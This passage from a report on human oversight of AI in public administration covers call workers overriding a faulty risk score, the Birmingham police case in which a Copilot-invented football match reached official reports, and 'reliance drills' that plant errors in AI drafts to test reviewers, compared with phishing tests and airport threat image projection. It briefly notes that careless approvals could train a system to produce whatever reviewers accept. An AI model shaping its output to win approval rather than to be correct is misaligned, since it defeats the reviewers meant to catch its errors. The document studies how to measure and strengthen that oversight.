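Within each pair, workers were about twice as likely to investigate when the score was too low, whereas the shares would have been equal if they had simply followed the tool. Whatever score appeared, they screened in roughly the same share of the cases that should have carried the mandatory label, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations also supported their choices. Of the screened-in cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

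Workers were worse at noticing when the score was too high. They screened out 43 percent of the cases with a wrong mandatory label, compared with 34 percent of all cases with the label. By a rough calculation, this gives a sensitivity (d′) of at least 0.2, versus about 0.8 for the underestimated scores in the table. Needing a supervisor's approval probably discouraged some workers who had doubts. In child protection, missing a child in danger also seems worse than investigating a family needlessly, so workers may have wanted stronger evidence before screening a case out.

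There are also signs of over-reliance. Before they had the tool, workers screened in about 45 percent of all calls and 58 percent of those the tool would have labelled mandatory. With the tool, they screened in 57 percent of the cases it labelled mandatory by mistake. That is close to the earlier rate for the riskiest families, even though the corrected scores for these cases fell below the tool's threshold. However, many may have fallen only just below it, and the study does not report how often workers would have investigated the same families without a score. The evidence is therefore only suggestive of over-reliance in the strict sense, where a person does worse with a tool than they would have done alone.

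De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results mainly to the information workers had besides the score. Workers had heard the call, which the tool had not taken into account. They could also open the county's records, which still held the correct history when the tool's query had returned a zero. They had time to look, and most importantly they knew how to read the records, because they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is an open question whether staff hired after August 2016 would do as well.

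The tool's plain display may have helped too, because it gave a number without reasons or a list of the facts behind it. With such a list, workers might have spotted the zeros and reported the fault, but they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. The AI in the benefits office writes out its reasons, so every day its reviewer risks trusting them instead of opening the records.

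These results show that call workers made better decisions than the wrong scores would have led them to make, but not that they noticed the scores were wrong. A worker who hears a caller describe a child in danger will screen the call in without asking why the score is 12. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if they had seen the tool's inputs, which implies they had not detected it. Workers can therefore protect individual families for months by overriding wrong scores while the system continues to produce the same error.

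The study found little sign of selective adherence. After the tool was introduced, screen-in rates for cases that should have been mandatory rose for both Black and White children, slightly more for White children, and did not vary with neighborhood poverty. These broad averages are reassuring, but they do not show whether workers were more willing to believe a wrong score about one group than about another.

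### A recent test with private-sector staff

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports one of the largest recent experiments on human oversight, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, not public officials. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times in a row. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well.

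One group decided alone. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third received them from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favored men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before making their choices, 60 percent had said they preferred German applicants.

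Participants who wanted to earn the most money had some reason to follow the generic models, which predicted performance more accurately (about 91 to 92 percent, against 85 percent for the fair ones), so their reliance was not simply blind trust. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The most useful finding for agencies is that telling participants about a system's bias did not make them less likely to follow it. An agency that issues a similar notice to caseworkers has little reason to expect a better result.

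The Joint Research Centre has also studied how public servants use generative AI. Its monitoring service, AI Watch (2026), describes 31 interviews across eight public administrations in the European Union. Employees valued generative AI as an assistant but worried about relying on it too much and losing skills. Many experimented with commercial tools outside official channels, a practice known as *shadow AI*. The interviews show that officials recognise the risk, but they do not show how many errors officials miss.

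### The gap in evidence over time

No published study appears to have followed the same officials over months of using an AI system and measured whether they caught fewer of its errors. The experiments with Dutch civil servants and police officers measured how each person responded to advice at a single point in time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public, rather than the same people over time. In the chatbot research that Spatola cites, people who had come to rely on direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors, but that research did not follow officials through their casework.

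Data from Allegheny County come closest to showing whether officials' vigilance changes over time. They cover the first 17 months of the tool's use. The share of high-risk cases that workers screened in rose sharply in the first month and stayed up, which shows that the tool's influence lasted. But De-Arteaga and colleagues pooled all 17 months when they examined how workers responded to wrong scores, so their figures can't show whether workers became less careful.

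A month-by-month analysis of the same records could help to settle this at little cost. It would have to account for staff turnover and for changes in the fault, since large scoring errors are easier to catch than small ones. Even so, it would cover real errors, experienced officials and a long period of use, which no laboratory experiment combines.

### The false match in Birmingham

Public accounts of AI errors in government rarely show what the human checkers did. A case involving West Midlands Police, in England, is an exception, because a parliamentary committee, the police inspectorate and the force's chief constable all published accounts of it.

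In November 2025 the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham. On 16 October the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on the safety of events, decided on the police's recommendation that the visiting club's fans should not attend. A week later, the police told the group in a written report that the club had last played in Britain in November 2023, against West Ham United. That match never took place. The false information came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that an intelligence manager had used to look up the club's last match in Britain.

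The chief constable later described how the false match passed through the force (Guildford, 2026). The table combines his dates with those of the parliamentary inquiry. In British policing, a "gold" commander sets the strategy for an operation and a "silver" commander plans how to carry it out.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | The intelligence manager searches with Copilot and emails the result to the silver commander, who notes it in his plan |
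| 17 September | The intelligence manager includes it in a briefing to the first gold meeting |
| 23 October | The match appears in the police report for the Safety Advisory Group |
| 1 December | Members of Parliament ask about it, and Guildford denies that it came from an AI search |
| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells them that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
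| 9 January | Guildford learns that the intelligence manager had used Copilot |

The false match was with the force for 48 days before it appeared in the written report, and somebody could have looked it up at each stage. The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but the Chief Inspector of Constabulary found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) that some of the material in the report had bypassed this unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

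Outsiders exposed the errors. In November, *The Sunday Times* reported that Dutch police did not recognise parts of the force's account of disorder at an earlier Maccabi Tel Aviv match in Amsterdam. Members of Parliament then questioned the chief constable about the match with West Ham. Copilot's role emerged when a member of the force contradicted the chief constable, telling Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match was "an AI hallucination".

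It is less clear how much harm the false match did. The advisory group made its original decision a week before it received the written report, and Cooke found that the police briefing at that meeting did not contain the report's additional errors. The force's account of the violence in Amsterdam was more important. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that some of the key claims in that account had also come from Copilot, and that senior officers repeated them to the advisory group and to Parliament. The committee did not publish the evidence for this or list every claim that came from the AI.

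The Amsterdam claims are better evidence of over-reliance than the invented match, because the force already had documents that contradicted its account. Its report described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into a river. According to Cooke, official Dutch reports that the force had assessed recorded that people, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. This resembles the finding with Dutch police officers, who followed AI advice when it matched their own judgment. However, the officers in that experiment knew that their advice came from an AI, while some senior commanders in Birmingham apparently did not know that an AI was the source of the claims when they repeated them.

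The published accounts do not show that anyone's vigilance had declined, because they include no evidence that the same staff had once checked such material more carefully or that they checked less as they got used to Copilot. The committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first disclose it to the chief constable. A force that believes it does not use AI has no reason to appoint a reviewer for AI output, so the clearest failing was that no one was assigned to check the output. Tests of how well reviewers catch errors would not have covered this search unless the force had known about it.

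The force also did a poor job of checking material that did not come from AI. According to the same report, Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. The figure in the force's own records was about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The chief constable later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption". Dutch commanders recalled mentioning 5,000 officers to the force, but about a different match, in Paris.

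## Testing staff with planted errors

The scoring fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a set of cases in which they knew the system had been wrong and could see what staff did about it. Agencies rarely have such cases, but they can create them by deliberately putting mistakes into AI output and recording whether reviewers catch them. Hunter and colleagues call an organised exercise of this kind a *reliance drill* and compare it to simulated phishing, in which employers send their own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

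The procedure has five steps. An organisation chooses a mistake to plant, assesses the risks, runs the drill, checks whether the drill itself has done harm, and corrects any over-reliance it finds. Users pass if they report every planted mistake, and investigators flag anyone who misses one as potentially over-reliant. That pass mark is too strict for casework. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of wrong drafts has only about a one-in-three chance of catching all five errors in a five-error drill, so most such reviewers would fail. An agency will usually learn more from a whole team's detection rate than from passing or failing each person.

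### The unaided baseline

Under Hunter and colleagues' definition, a missed error alone doesn't prove over-reliance, because a reviewer who approves a misstated income rule might have made the same mistake unaided. The office can test for this by comparing groups, since a reviewer given the same claim twice would remember it. Suppose it hands out similar claims at random, some with no draft and some with a draft that misstates the rule. If 90 percent of reviewers without a draft get the income right and 60 percent of those with the wrong draft do, the draft must have misled at least 30 percent of reviewers on a problem they would have solved unaided. If both figures were 60 percent, the missed errors would be no evidence of over-reliance, and training in the income rules would probably help more than training about AI.

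The office should measure a reviewer's baseline accuracy, without the AI, under normal working conditions. Hunter and colleagues regard even a minor planted mistake as a fair test for tasks that a person can complete without error "given enough time". But a reviewer with ten minutes per claim may not have enough time. If the office measures her baseline over a relaxed half hour, it will mistake the effects of haste for over-reliance. A claimant who needs an emergency payment may also be better served by an approximate figure today than by an exact one next week. In such cases, managers have to decide in advance how large a mistake makes the AI's draft worse than the reviewer's own slower work.

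### Choosing the error

Investigators can plant an error by editing the AI's output by hand or by instructing the model to make one. Hunter and colleagues demonstrated the second method with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They told it to give a false answer with a very short, convincing explanation, and it attributed a heart sound to the wrong disorder. Without the instruction, it typically answered correctly. This method scales well, but someone still has to check that each altered draft contains exactly one mistake and record what it is. A model told to be brief may also write drafts that look different from the usual ones, so reviewers could learn to recognise the altered drafts.

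Planted errors are better copied from mistakes the system has actually made. An office that checks samples of its AI's output will already have some, such as the 45 asylum interview summaries that failed the Home Office's check, and can put the same kinds of mistake into other files. Gan and Gan recommend planting errors in cases that are otherwise verified. A second, natural mistake in the file would make it impossible to score the reviewer's response properly. They also point out that the test measures detection only of the kinds of error it includes. For example, a team that catches every misread payslip may still miss misapplied residence rules.

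The errors an office plants should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may have different blind spots from AI reviewers, but they plausibly share this one. A reviewer who checks each statement in a draft against the file can still miss an allowance that the draft never mentions.

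How subtle the error is also matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. When they missed the silent defects, they were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem, or saw evidence of it and misread it. In the benefits office, naming the wrong claimant is an obvious error, and a reviewer who approves that draft has almost certainly not read it. The misstated income rule is harder to spot. An omitted allowance that depends on two separate documents is harder still, and many reviewers might miss it unaided.

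If a reviewer misses an obvious error, that is strong evidence of over-reliance. Missing a subtle one is weak evidence unless the office has a baseline for comparison. But a reviewer could catch every error by skimming if the test included only obvious ones. Hunter and colleagues suggest planting mistakes of varying severity where an organisation has no clear threshold for what counts as a bad answer, which seems right for casework generally.

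### One drill in the benefits office

Suppose a claimant has received three months of unpaid wages in one payment. The office's rule spreads such a payment over the months it covers, and an expert has confirmed that the AI's draft applies the rule correctly. The drill team rewrites one paragraph so that the draft counts the whole sum in the month it arrived, then changes the income figure and the outcome to match, which turns an award into a refusal. The payslip in the file still shows that the payment covered three months.

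The team then carries out the risk assessment. It puts a block on the claim before the reviewer sees it. Her "approve" button works as usual, but the software holds back the decision letter, the payment instruction and any message to other systems. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as an *attempt* to follow bad advice, so the team can measure it from the click alone. If the drill software crashes, the letter must stay unsent. The team also leaves out urgent claims, such as those from tenants facing eviction, and sets a deadline for sending the correct decision, whether or not the reviewer has opened the file.

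The block does not stop a careful reviewer, puzzled by the draft, from phoning the claimant to ask about the payment, which would make the claimant worry about a problem that doesn't exist. The planted error should therefore be one that the reviewer can resolve from the file alone. Before she contacts anyone outside the office, she also needs to be able to ask someone whether the case is a drill.

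During the drill, the software logs which documents she opens, what she changes and whether she approves the draft. Recording only whether she caught or missed the error is not enough, because she might correct the income figure but leave the wrong rule in the letter, or send the draft back over a spelling mistake without noticing the rule. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists an earlier experiment with finer categories, in which researchers put invented source content into an AI assistant's output and recorded whether people copied the text, added to it, edited it or corrected it.

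When the drill ends, the team restores the correct draft and moves the altered one to a separate log, where an auditor can find it but a later caseworker can't mistake it for a real decision. The team also removes the case from the office's performance figures and from any data the supplier uses to improve the model. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals can train a system to produce whatever reviewers will accept, and an approved refusal that the office knows is wrong would be especially harmful training data.

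A supervisor then shows the reviewer the payslip and the rule and asks what she looked at. If she missed the error, the supervisor can give her a similar claim without a draft to help show whether she knows the rule. Hunter and colleagues would start with a warning and use a training course only for people who keep missing errors. If many reviewers miss the same error, they would look for a fault in the process and, in the extreme case, withdraw the AI.

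### Live, delayed and sandbox versions

The drill above is live, meaning that it uses a current claim in the ordinary queue. An office can also run a delayed drill, where it decides the claim correctly and gives a reviewer an altered copy some days later. Or it can test staff in a sandbox, a separate system with no connection to real decisions.

| Version | What the reviewer works on | Main weakness |
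|---|---|---|
| Live | A current claim with an altered draft | If the block fails, the claimant gets a wrong decision |
| Delayed | An altered copy of a claim that the office has already decided | The reviewer may notice that the claim is old |
| Sandbox | Practice claims, at a time she knows about | She may check more carefully than on an ordinary day |

Hunter and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and risk in drills that test staff with planted errors. In their medical example, an AI drafts replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate mistake. The system stops doctors from sending emails during a drill, but a doctor with an urgent message can suspend the drill. For military operators who watch for threats, they would allow drills only in a training environment, with long sessions to reproduce the strain of keeping watch. They rule out live drills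 for the command of nuclear weapons.

For most benefits decisions, the delayed version is probably the best choice. The reviewer encounters the planted error in her normal work, but the claimant already has the right decision and the false draft never enters the official file. The technical difficulty is that the case system must show the copy as an open claim with plausible dates while keeping it separate from the real one. Airport security has long done something similar by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

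Sandbox tests can also overstate vigilance if too many of the drafts contain errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) offers a good model for scoring these tests. Its participants judged a mix of sound and faulty AI drafts, and the researchers counted accepting a faulty draft as over-reliance and rejecting a sound one as under-reliance. But three of the five drafts contained errors, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. A reviewer who finds something wrong with most of the practice claims will soon expect it, and her score will overstate how well she catches errors in her real work. A realistic sandbox test needs many sound drafts for each faulty one, which makes it long.

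Live and delayed drills can also change how rare an error is. If a real back-payment error turns up once in several thousand drafts, planting one in every thousand makes it several times more common, and reviewers may become better at noticing it. A low planting rate limits this effect but produces little data. At one planted error in a thousand drafts, a reviewer who handles 20 drafts a day would see one about every ten weeks. This is far too rare to judge her individually, so the office would have to pool results across staff.

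### Effects on the reviewers

Unannounced drills involve some deception, but an agency can keep their timing secret without hiding that they take place. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a study at a company whose employees knew that it sometimes sent fake scam emails. The company did not ask for their consent to the study or debrief them afterwards. It also had to cancel one test, a fake message from the chief executive, because it caused confusion. An agency should be able to do better by explaining the programme before it starts and each drill after it ends.

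Hunter and colleagues worry that staff who know they "may be tricked at any moment" will become anxious, and they recommend monitoring morale and mental health. The evidence on how employees feel about phishing tests is mixed. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, notes that employees who agreed to interviews tended to see the tests as a useful chance to learn, while other studies reported stress and fatigue. People who volunteer for an interview may be more comfortable with the tests than their colleagues.

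The usefulness of planted errors probably depends largely on what managers do with the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If managers instead used the results to rate individuals, the scores would become less reliable because staff would have a reason to aim for them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Reviewers would warn each other about drills and study the drill team's habits, so their scores would rise while they missed as many real errors as before. Reporting results only by team would reduce the temptation to do this. Hunter and colleagues mention that staff could also avoid drills by using outside AI tools that the organisation doesn't monitor. As the West Midlands Police case shows, the agency would then have AI output that no one is assigned to check.

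Drills can also make reviewers too suspicious, so the office should track how many sound drafts they reject before and after a drill. If the detection rate and the false alarm rate both rise, reviewers may only have become more willing to object. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, staff reported 7,191 suspicious emails that were not part of the tests, and 3,531 of them were harmless. An automated filter dealt with most reports, so the IT department had to decide only 689. A benefits office has no such filter for rejected drafts, and each sound draft that reviewers reject delays a claim.

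### Testing people and AI together before launch

Drills that start only after the AI is in use can't show how reviewers performed at the beginning. Researchers writing in AI Frontiers describe a way to measure this before launch, called Joint Activity Testing. It measures how people perform with an AI when the AI does well, does moderately well, and fails. In their 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. The researchers compared ratings made without AI to those made with a predicted risk of emergency, highlighted vital signs, or both.

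Nurses performed well if they were more concerned about patients who had needed emergency attention than about those who had not. They did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. A fall of 100 percent would mean that nurses could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger fall would mean that they were more worried about the wrong patients. Adding highlighted vital signs to the predictions made no significant difference, which gives offices less reason to expect that an AI's stated reasons will help reviewers catch its mistakes.

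When working alone, the nurses had easily handled some of the cases on which the AI did worst. This is over-reliance in Hunter and colleagues' sense, and the researchers could detect it because they had measured unaided performance. However, nearly all the participants were students. The researchers are also developing software for this kind of test, so they have an interest in its success.

A benefits office could do the same with old claims whose correct outcome it knows. Reviewers would assess some with no draft, some with a correct draft and some with a wrong one. Six months after launch, the office would repeat the test with new claims and the same kinds of error. It should not compare the first sandbox test with a later unannounced drill, since detection could differ just because reviewers knew about one and not the other. If the office plans live or delayed drills, it needs to run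 the first ones in the opening weeks.

The new claims must also be as hard as the old ones, because phishing tests show that difficulty can greatly change the results. Ho and colleagues analysed ten fake emails that a Californian hospital system sent to over 19,500 employees in 2023. Among staff who received no training, 1.6 percent clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password, and 31 percent clicked the link in one about vacation policy. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) uses a scale from NIST, the US standards agency, to grade emails by how many warning signs they contain and how well they fit the recipient's work. At a financial technology firm, 7 percent of staff clicked on emails rated easy to spot and 15 percent on those rated hard to spot.

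If an office planted an easy error in January and a hard one in July, its detection rate could fall even if its reviewers were just as vigilant. To prevent this, it could grade planted errors by difficulty, based on how many documents contradict the draft and how plausible the draft looks. It could also randomly choose half the reviewers to get one set of errors in January and a second set in July, and give the other half the same sets in reverse order.

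### Whether drills teach people anything

Employers usually hope that phishing tests will train staff as well as measure them. Someone who clicks the link in a fake email typically lands on a page that explains the mistake. Large field studies suggest that these pages do little good and may do harm.

Lain and colleagues followed 14,733 employees for 15 months and sent each of them eight fake emails. Half of the employees, chosen at random, were to see a training page if they did what a scammer would want, such as entering a password. This group made such mistakes 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the other half. The page may have reassured people. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe, but the questionnaire had only 151 complete responses, so this explanation is tentative. The study also tested only one training page, which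 employees were free to ignore, so the result may not apply to training in general.

Ho and colleagues found that training had a small benefit. Across the ten emails, the four groups that saw different kinds of training after clicking had an average failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group, which saw only an error page. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

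Rozema and Davis tested training that staff had to complete before they received a fake email, and found no significant effect on whether they clicked on it or reported it. Only 462 of the 12,511 participants were untrained, and each person received a single email, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

If the lessons matter so little, any improvement may come from the reminder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) compared training pages with a simple warning about the consequences of failing more tests, in a study of 4,554 employees who received three fake emails over six weeks. The warning worked at least as well. Training the next day worked about as well as training straight after the mistake, and rewards for reporting fake emails made no observable difference. These results suggest that a benefits office can delay a debriefing until the reviewer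 has time for it, and that any gain in vigilance may fade when the drills stop.

Failing one test can make people more likely to fail the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. Of those who clicked in one campaign, 20 percent clicked in the next, compared with 9 percent of those who had not. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these differences and for earlier training, the paper estimates that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. It suggests that failing without consequences may embolden people.

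The effect largely disappeared when the training page used emotional or rule-of-thumb messages, or clearly urged people to report suspicious emails. Pages that marked up the clues in the email made it slightly worse. A supervisor might therefore do better to tell a reviewer what to do next time, such as opening the payslip before approving, than to go through every clue she missed. The evidence is thin because each campaign had its own email and its own page, so their effects are hard to separate.

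On present evidence, agencies should use planted errors to measure detection but should not count on them to improve it. Agencies can also learn little about individuals from the results. In a typical month at the hospital system, about 10 percent of employees failed the phishing test, but over eight months more than half clicked at least once, so passing one test was a poor guide to the next. Reliance drills might still teach more than phishing tests do, though nobody has yet shown this. Checking drafts is a reviewer's main task, whereas spotting scams distracts most people from their work, and a conversation with a supervisor is harder to dismiss than a web page.

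### The trial that Hunter and colleagues proposed

Hunter and colleagues outlined a randomised trial of reliance drills in 2024 but did not run it, and no such trial appears to have been published since. They proposed that at least about 150 medical students answer 50 to 100 difficult multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work alone and a second would have AI advice. A third would have the same advice, but it would be deliberately wrong on one or two unscored questions. These students would learn how they had done on the planted errors before continuing.

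The group working alone is the baseline. If it answered some questions correctly more often than the second group, that would reveal over-reliance, and a smaller gap for the third group would suggest that the drill had reduced it. If the third group scored lower overall than the second, its members might have become too distrustful of good advice. Hunter and colleagues also suggest an optional fourth group that sees the planted errors but gets no feedback, which would help separate the effect of seeing wrong advice from the effect of being told it was wrong.

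Jones and colleagues came close to this comparison in their feedback experiments. But they did not test the combination found in a drill, where reviewers learn about a failure of a system that is otherwise nearly always right.

Even if the proposed trial succeeded, it would show only that a drill can change behavior within an hour. Gan and Gan have proposed a longer study, also not yet run, in which teams would receive an automated checking tool in random order and take repeated tests of how well they catch errors without it. An agency could likewise introduce reliance drills office by office in random order. To see whether fewer real errors reached claimants in offices that had started the drills, it would need a measure independent of them, such as expert checks of a sample of approved decisions.

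## Airport screening as a working precedent

Reliance drills for AI are still mostly a proposal, but airports have been inserting fictional threats into their staff's daily work for more than two decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener, the security officer who inspects the image, presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item. The software records her response and immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the image again with the item removed. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.

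### Origin and uses

The method grew out of the Aviation Security Improvement Act of 1990, in which the US Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to improve the human side of airport security. Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, planned a trial at Los Angeles International Airport. They worried that screeners who go months or years without seeing a bomb stop expecting one. Projecting fictional bombs would keep up that expectation and teach screeners what bombs look like. The projections also had to make screeners better at telling threats from harmless objects, because false alarms would rise if screeners only became more willing to flag items. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported in June 2000 that the system would soon reach US checkpoints.

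The CTX 5000, a scanner for checked baggage, automatically searched each bag for explosives, cleared the bags in which it found nothing and sent the rest to an operator. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) proposed using projected threats to test how well operators judged the scanner's alarms. Because real bombs are so rare, nearly every alarm was false, and an operator who dismissed them all would nearly always have been right. The reviewer in the benefits office would likewise nearly always be right to approve the draft. In both jobs, planted cases can show whether someone is checking or just giving the usual answer.

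Airports now typically add a fictional threat to the X-ray images of 1 to 4 percent of bags. These images train screeners and counter the prevalence effect, in which people miss targets that rarely appear. Airports also use the results to assess individual screeners. At many airports, under European Union rules, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

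Agencies can also use the records to test work rules. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection to prevent their performance from declining. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes a four-month field study in which one group could continue for up to 60 minutes. Their detection rate for projected threats fell during a session only when they had many images to inspect per minute. A benefits agency could likewise plant errors to find out how many drafts an hour a reviewer can check before she starts missing mistakes.

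### Four years at one airport

The best evidence on whether projection scores are trustworthy comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, a 2025 paper by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The software added threats to 2.9 percent of cabin bags. The average screener saw 345 projected threats in half a year, which implies that she inspected roughly 12,000 bags.

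Screeners' average detection rate rose over the four years. The data are one of the few long records of people looking for rare targets at work, and they show no sign of declining vigilance. But the reason for the rise is unclear. Screeners may have become more skilled, the airport may have trained or selected them better, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Someone who worked all four years at the average rate saw about 2,760 projections, drawn from two libraries of roughly 250 objects each. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images every year, but many objects must still have come up repeatedly. The study also had no comparison group working without projections, so it can't show that the projections kept screeners alert.

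To check whether the scores reflected an ability to find real weapons, Buser and colleagues then compared them with results from *covert tests*, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of these tests, and their odds of finding it were 46 percent higher for each standard deviation increase in their projection score. By a rough calculation, a screener one standard deviation above average would find 85 percent of the items, and one the same distance below average would find 72 percent. The difficulty of the test mattered more, as the odds of finding an item in the hardest tests were only 12 percent of the odds in the easiest ones.

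The paper gives two totals for the covert tests, 1,184 and 1,194. The lower figure is almost certainly the right one for the final analysis, because it matches the reported 468 screeners and average of 2.53 tests each. The higher figure matches an earlier version of the study in Buser's thesis and is probably left over from that draft. The paper also gives two figures for the increase in the odds, 48 percent in the text, as in the thesis, and 46 percent in the table of results. A breakdown of the tests by type of item adds up to 1,483, which matches neither total. These discrepancies do not change the finding that better projection scores were associated with better results in covert tests.

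### How many tests a fair score needs

A screener who catches 16 of 20 projected threats might be average, or she might be very good and have happened to get some hard images. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance, so a test with a reliability of 0.7 owes 30 percent of its variation to chance. Buser and colleagues estimated reliability by randomly splitting each screener's responses into two halves and measuring how closely the two scores agreed across all screeners. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results.

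Longer tests are more reliable because luck evens out. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much:

r2 = k·r1 / (1 + (k − 1)·r1)

Here r1 is the reliability of the original test, and r2 is the reliability of a test k times as long. If 100 projections give a reliability of 0.7, then 200 give (2 × 0.7) / (1 + 0.7), or 0.82. To reach 0.8, the test has to be 1.71 times as long, or about 171 projections. To reach 0.9, it has to be 3.86 times as long, or about 386.

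The formula matched the airport's data closely, but the starting point changed over time. The table compares the calculation above with the number of projections each screener needed in the first and last six months of the study.

| Reliability | If 100 give 0.7 | First half-year | Last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 171 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 386 | 357 | 728 |

Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Individual scores need higher reliability because chance errors largely cancel out in a group's average but not in one person's score.

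If an airport retrains everyone who scores below 75 percent, a screener who would detect 80 percent of threats in the long run has about a 9 percent chance of failing a test of 100 randomly selected projections. In an airport with 500 equally good screeners, around 45 would have to retrain because of bad luck. With 386 projections, the chance of failing drops below 1 percent, but many screeners never see that many. In the first half-year, 52 percent of screeners saw too few for a reliability of 0.9, and in the last half-year all of them saw too few.

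The numbers in the table grew even though the error in each screener's score shrank over the four years. As more people approached a perfect score, the real differences between them shrank even faster than the error, which is called a *ceiling effect*, so the test became worse at ranking screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90 percent.

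An agency can measure how well an office catches errors by pooling its reviewers' results, without ranking the reviewers. It should check the margin of error around the pooled detection rate rather than reliability. If every reviewer caught exactly 80 percent of planted errors, a test of individual differences would have a reliability of zero, but it could still measure the office's detection rate accurately.

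### Weaknesses of the projected images

Screeners can sometimes spot a projection because it looks wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from a European airport. The screeners judged that 34 percent had a visual artefact or showed an implausible situation. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was in plain view, where no attacker would put it. These problems affected 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags.

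Unrealistic projected images are probably easier to detect than real threats, which would inflate the scores. At the airport in the 2025 study, detection rates were higher for projected images than for covert tests. The scores can therefore help identify the better screeners, but they don't measure what share of real threats people find. Unrealistic images could also teach screeners to look for glitches instead of weapons.

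One remedy is to prepare an image of a whole bag containing a threat and check it before use. Because the image doesn't match a bag on the conveyor belt, this works only where screeners can't see the bags themselves. With this method, airports can also include images of harmless bags and count false alarms, a count that most airport data lack. The system in the 2025 study recorded only the total number of bags screeners rejected, and many of those broke rules about liquids or electronics. As Buser points out in her thesis, screeners can raise their scores simply by rejecting more bags.

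Immediate feedback may also lead a screener who only ever meets fictional threats to assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests with physical items. In the benefits office, a reviewer who questions a draft and learns that it isn't a drill might likewise conclude that the draft is fine. The message on her screen should tell her that the suspected error may be real and that she needs to resolve it.

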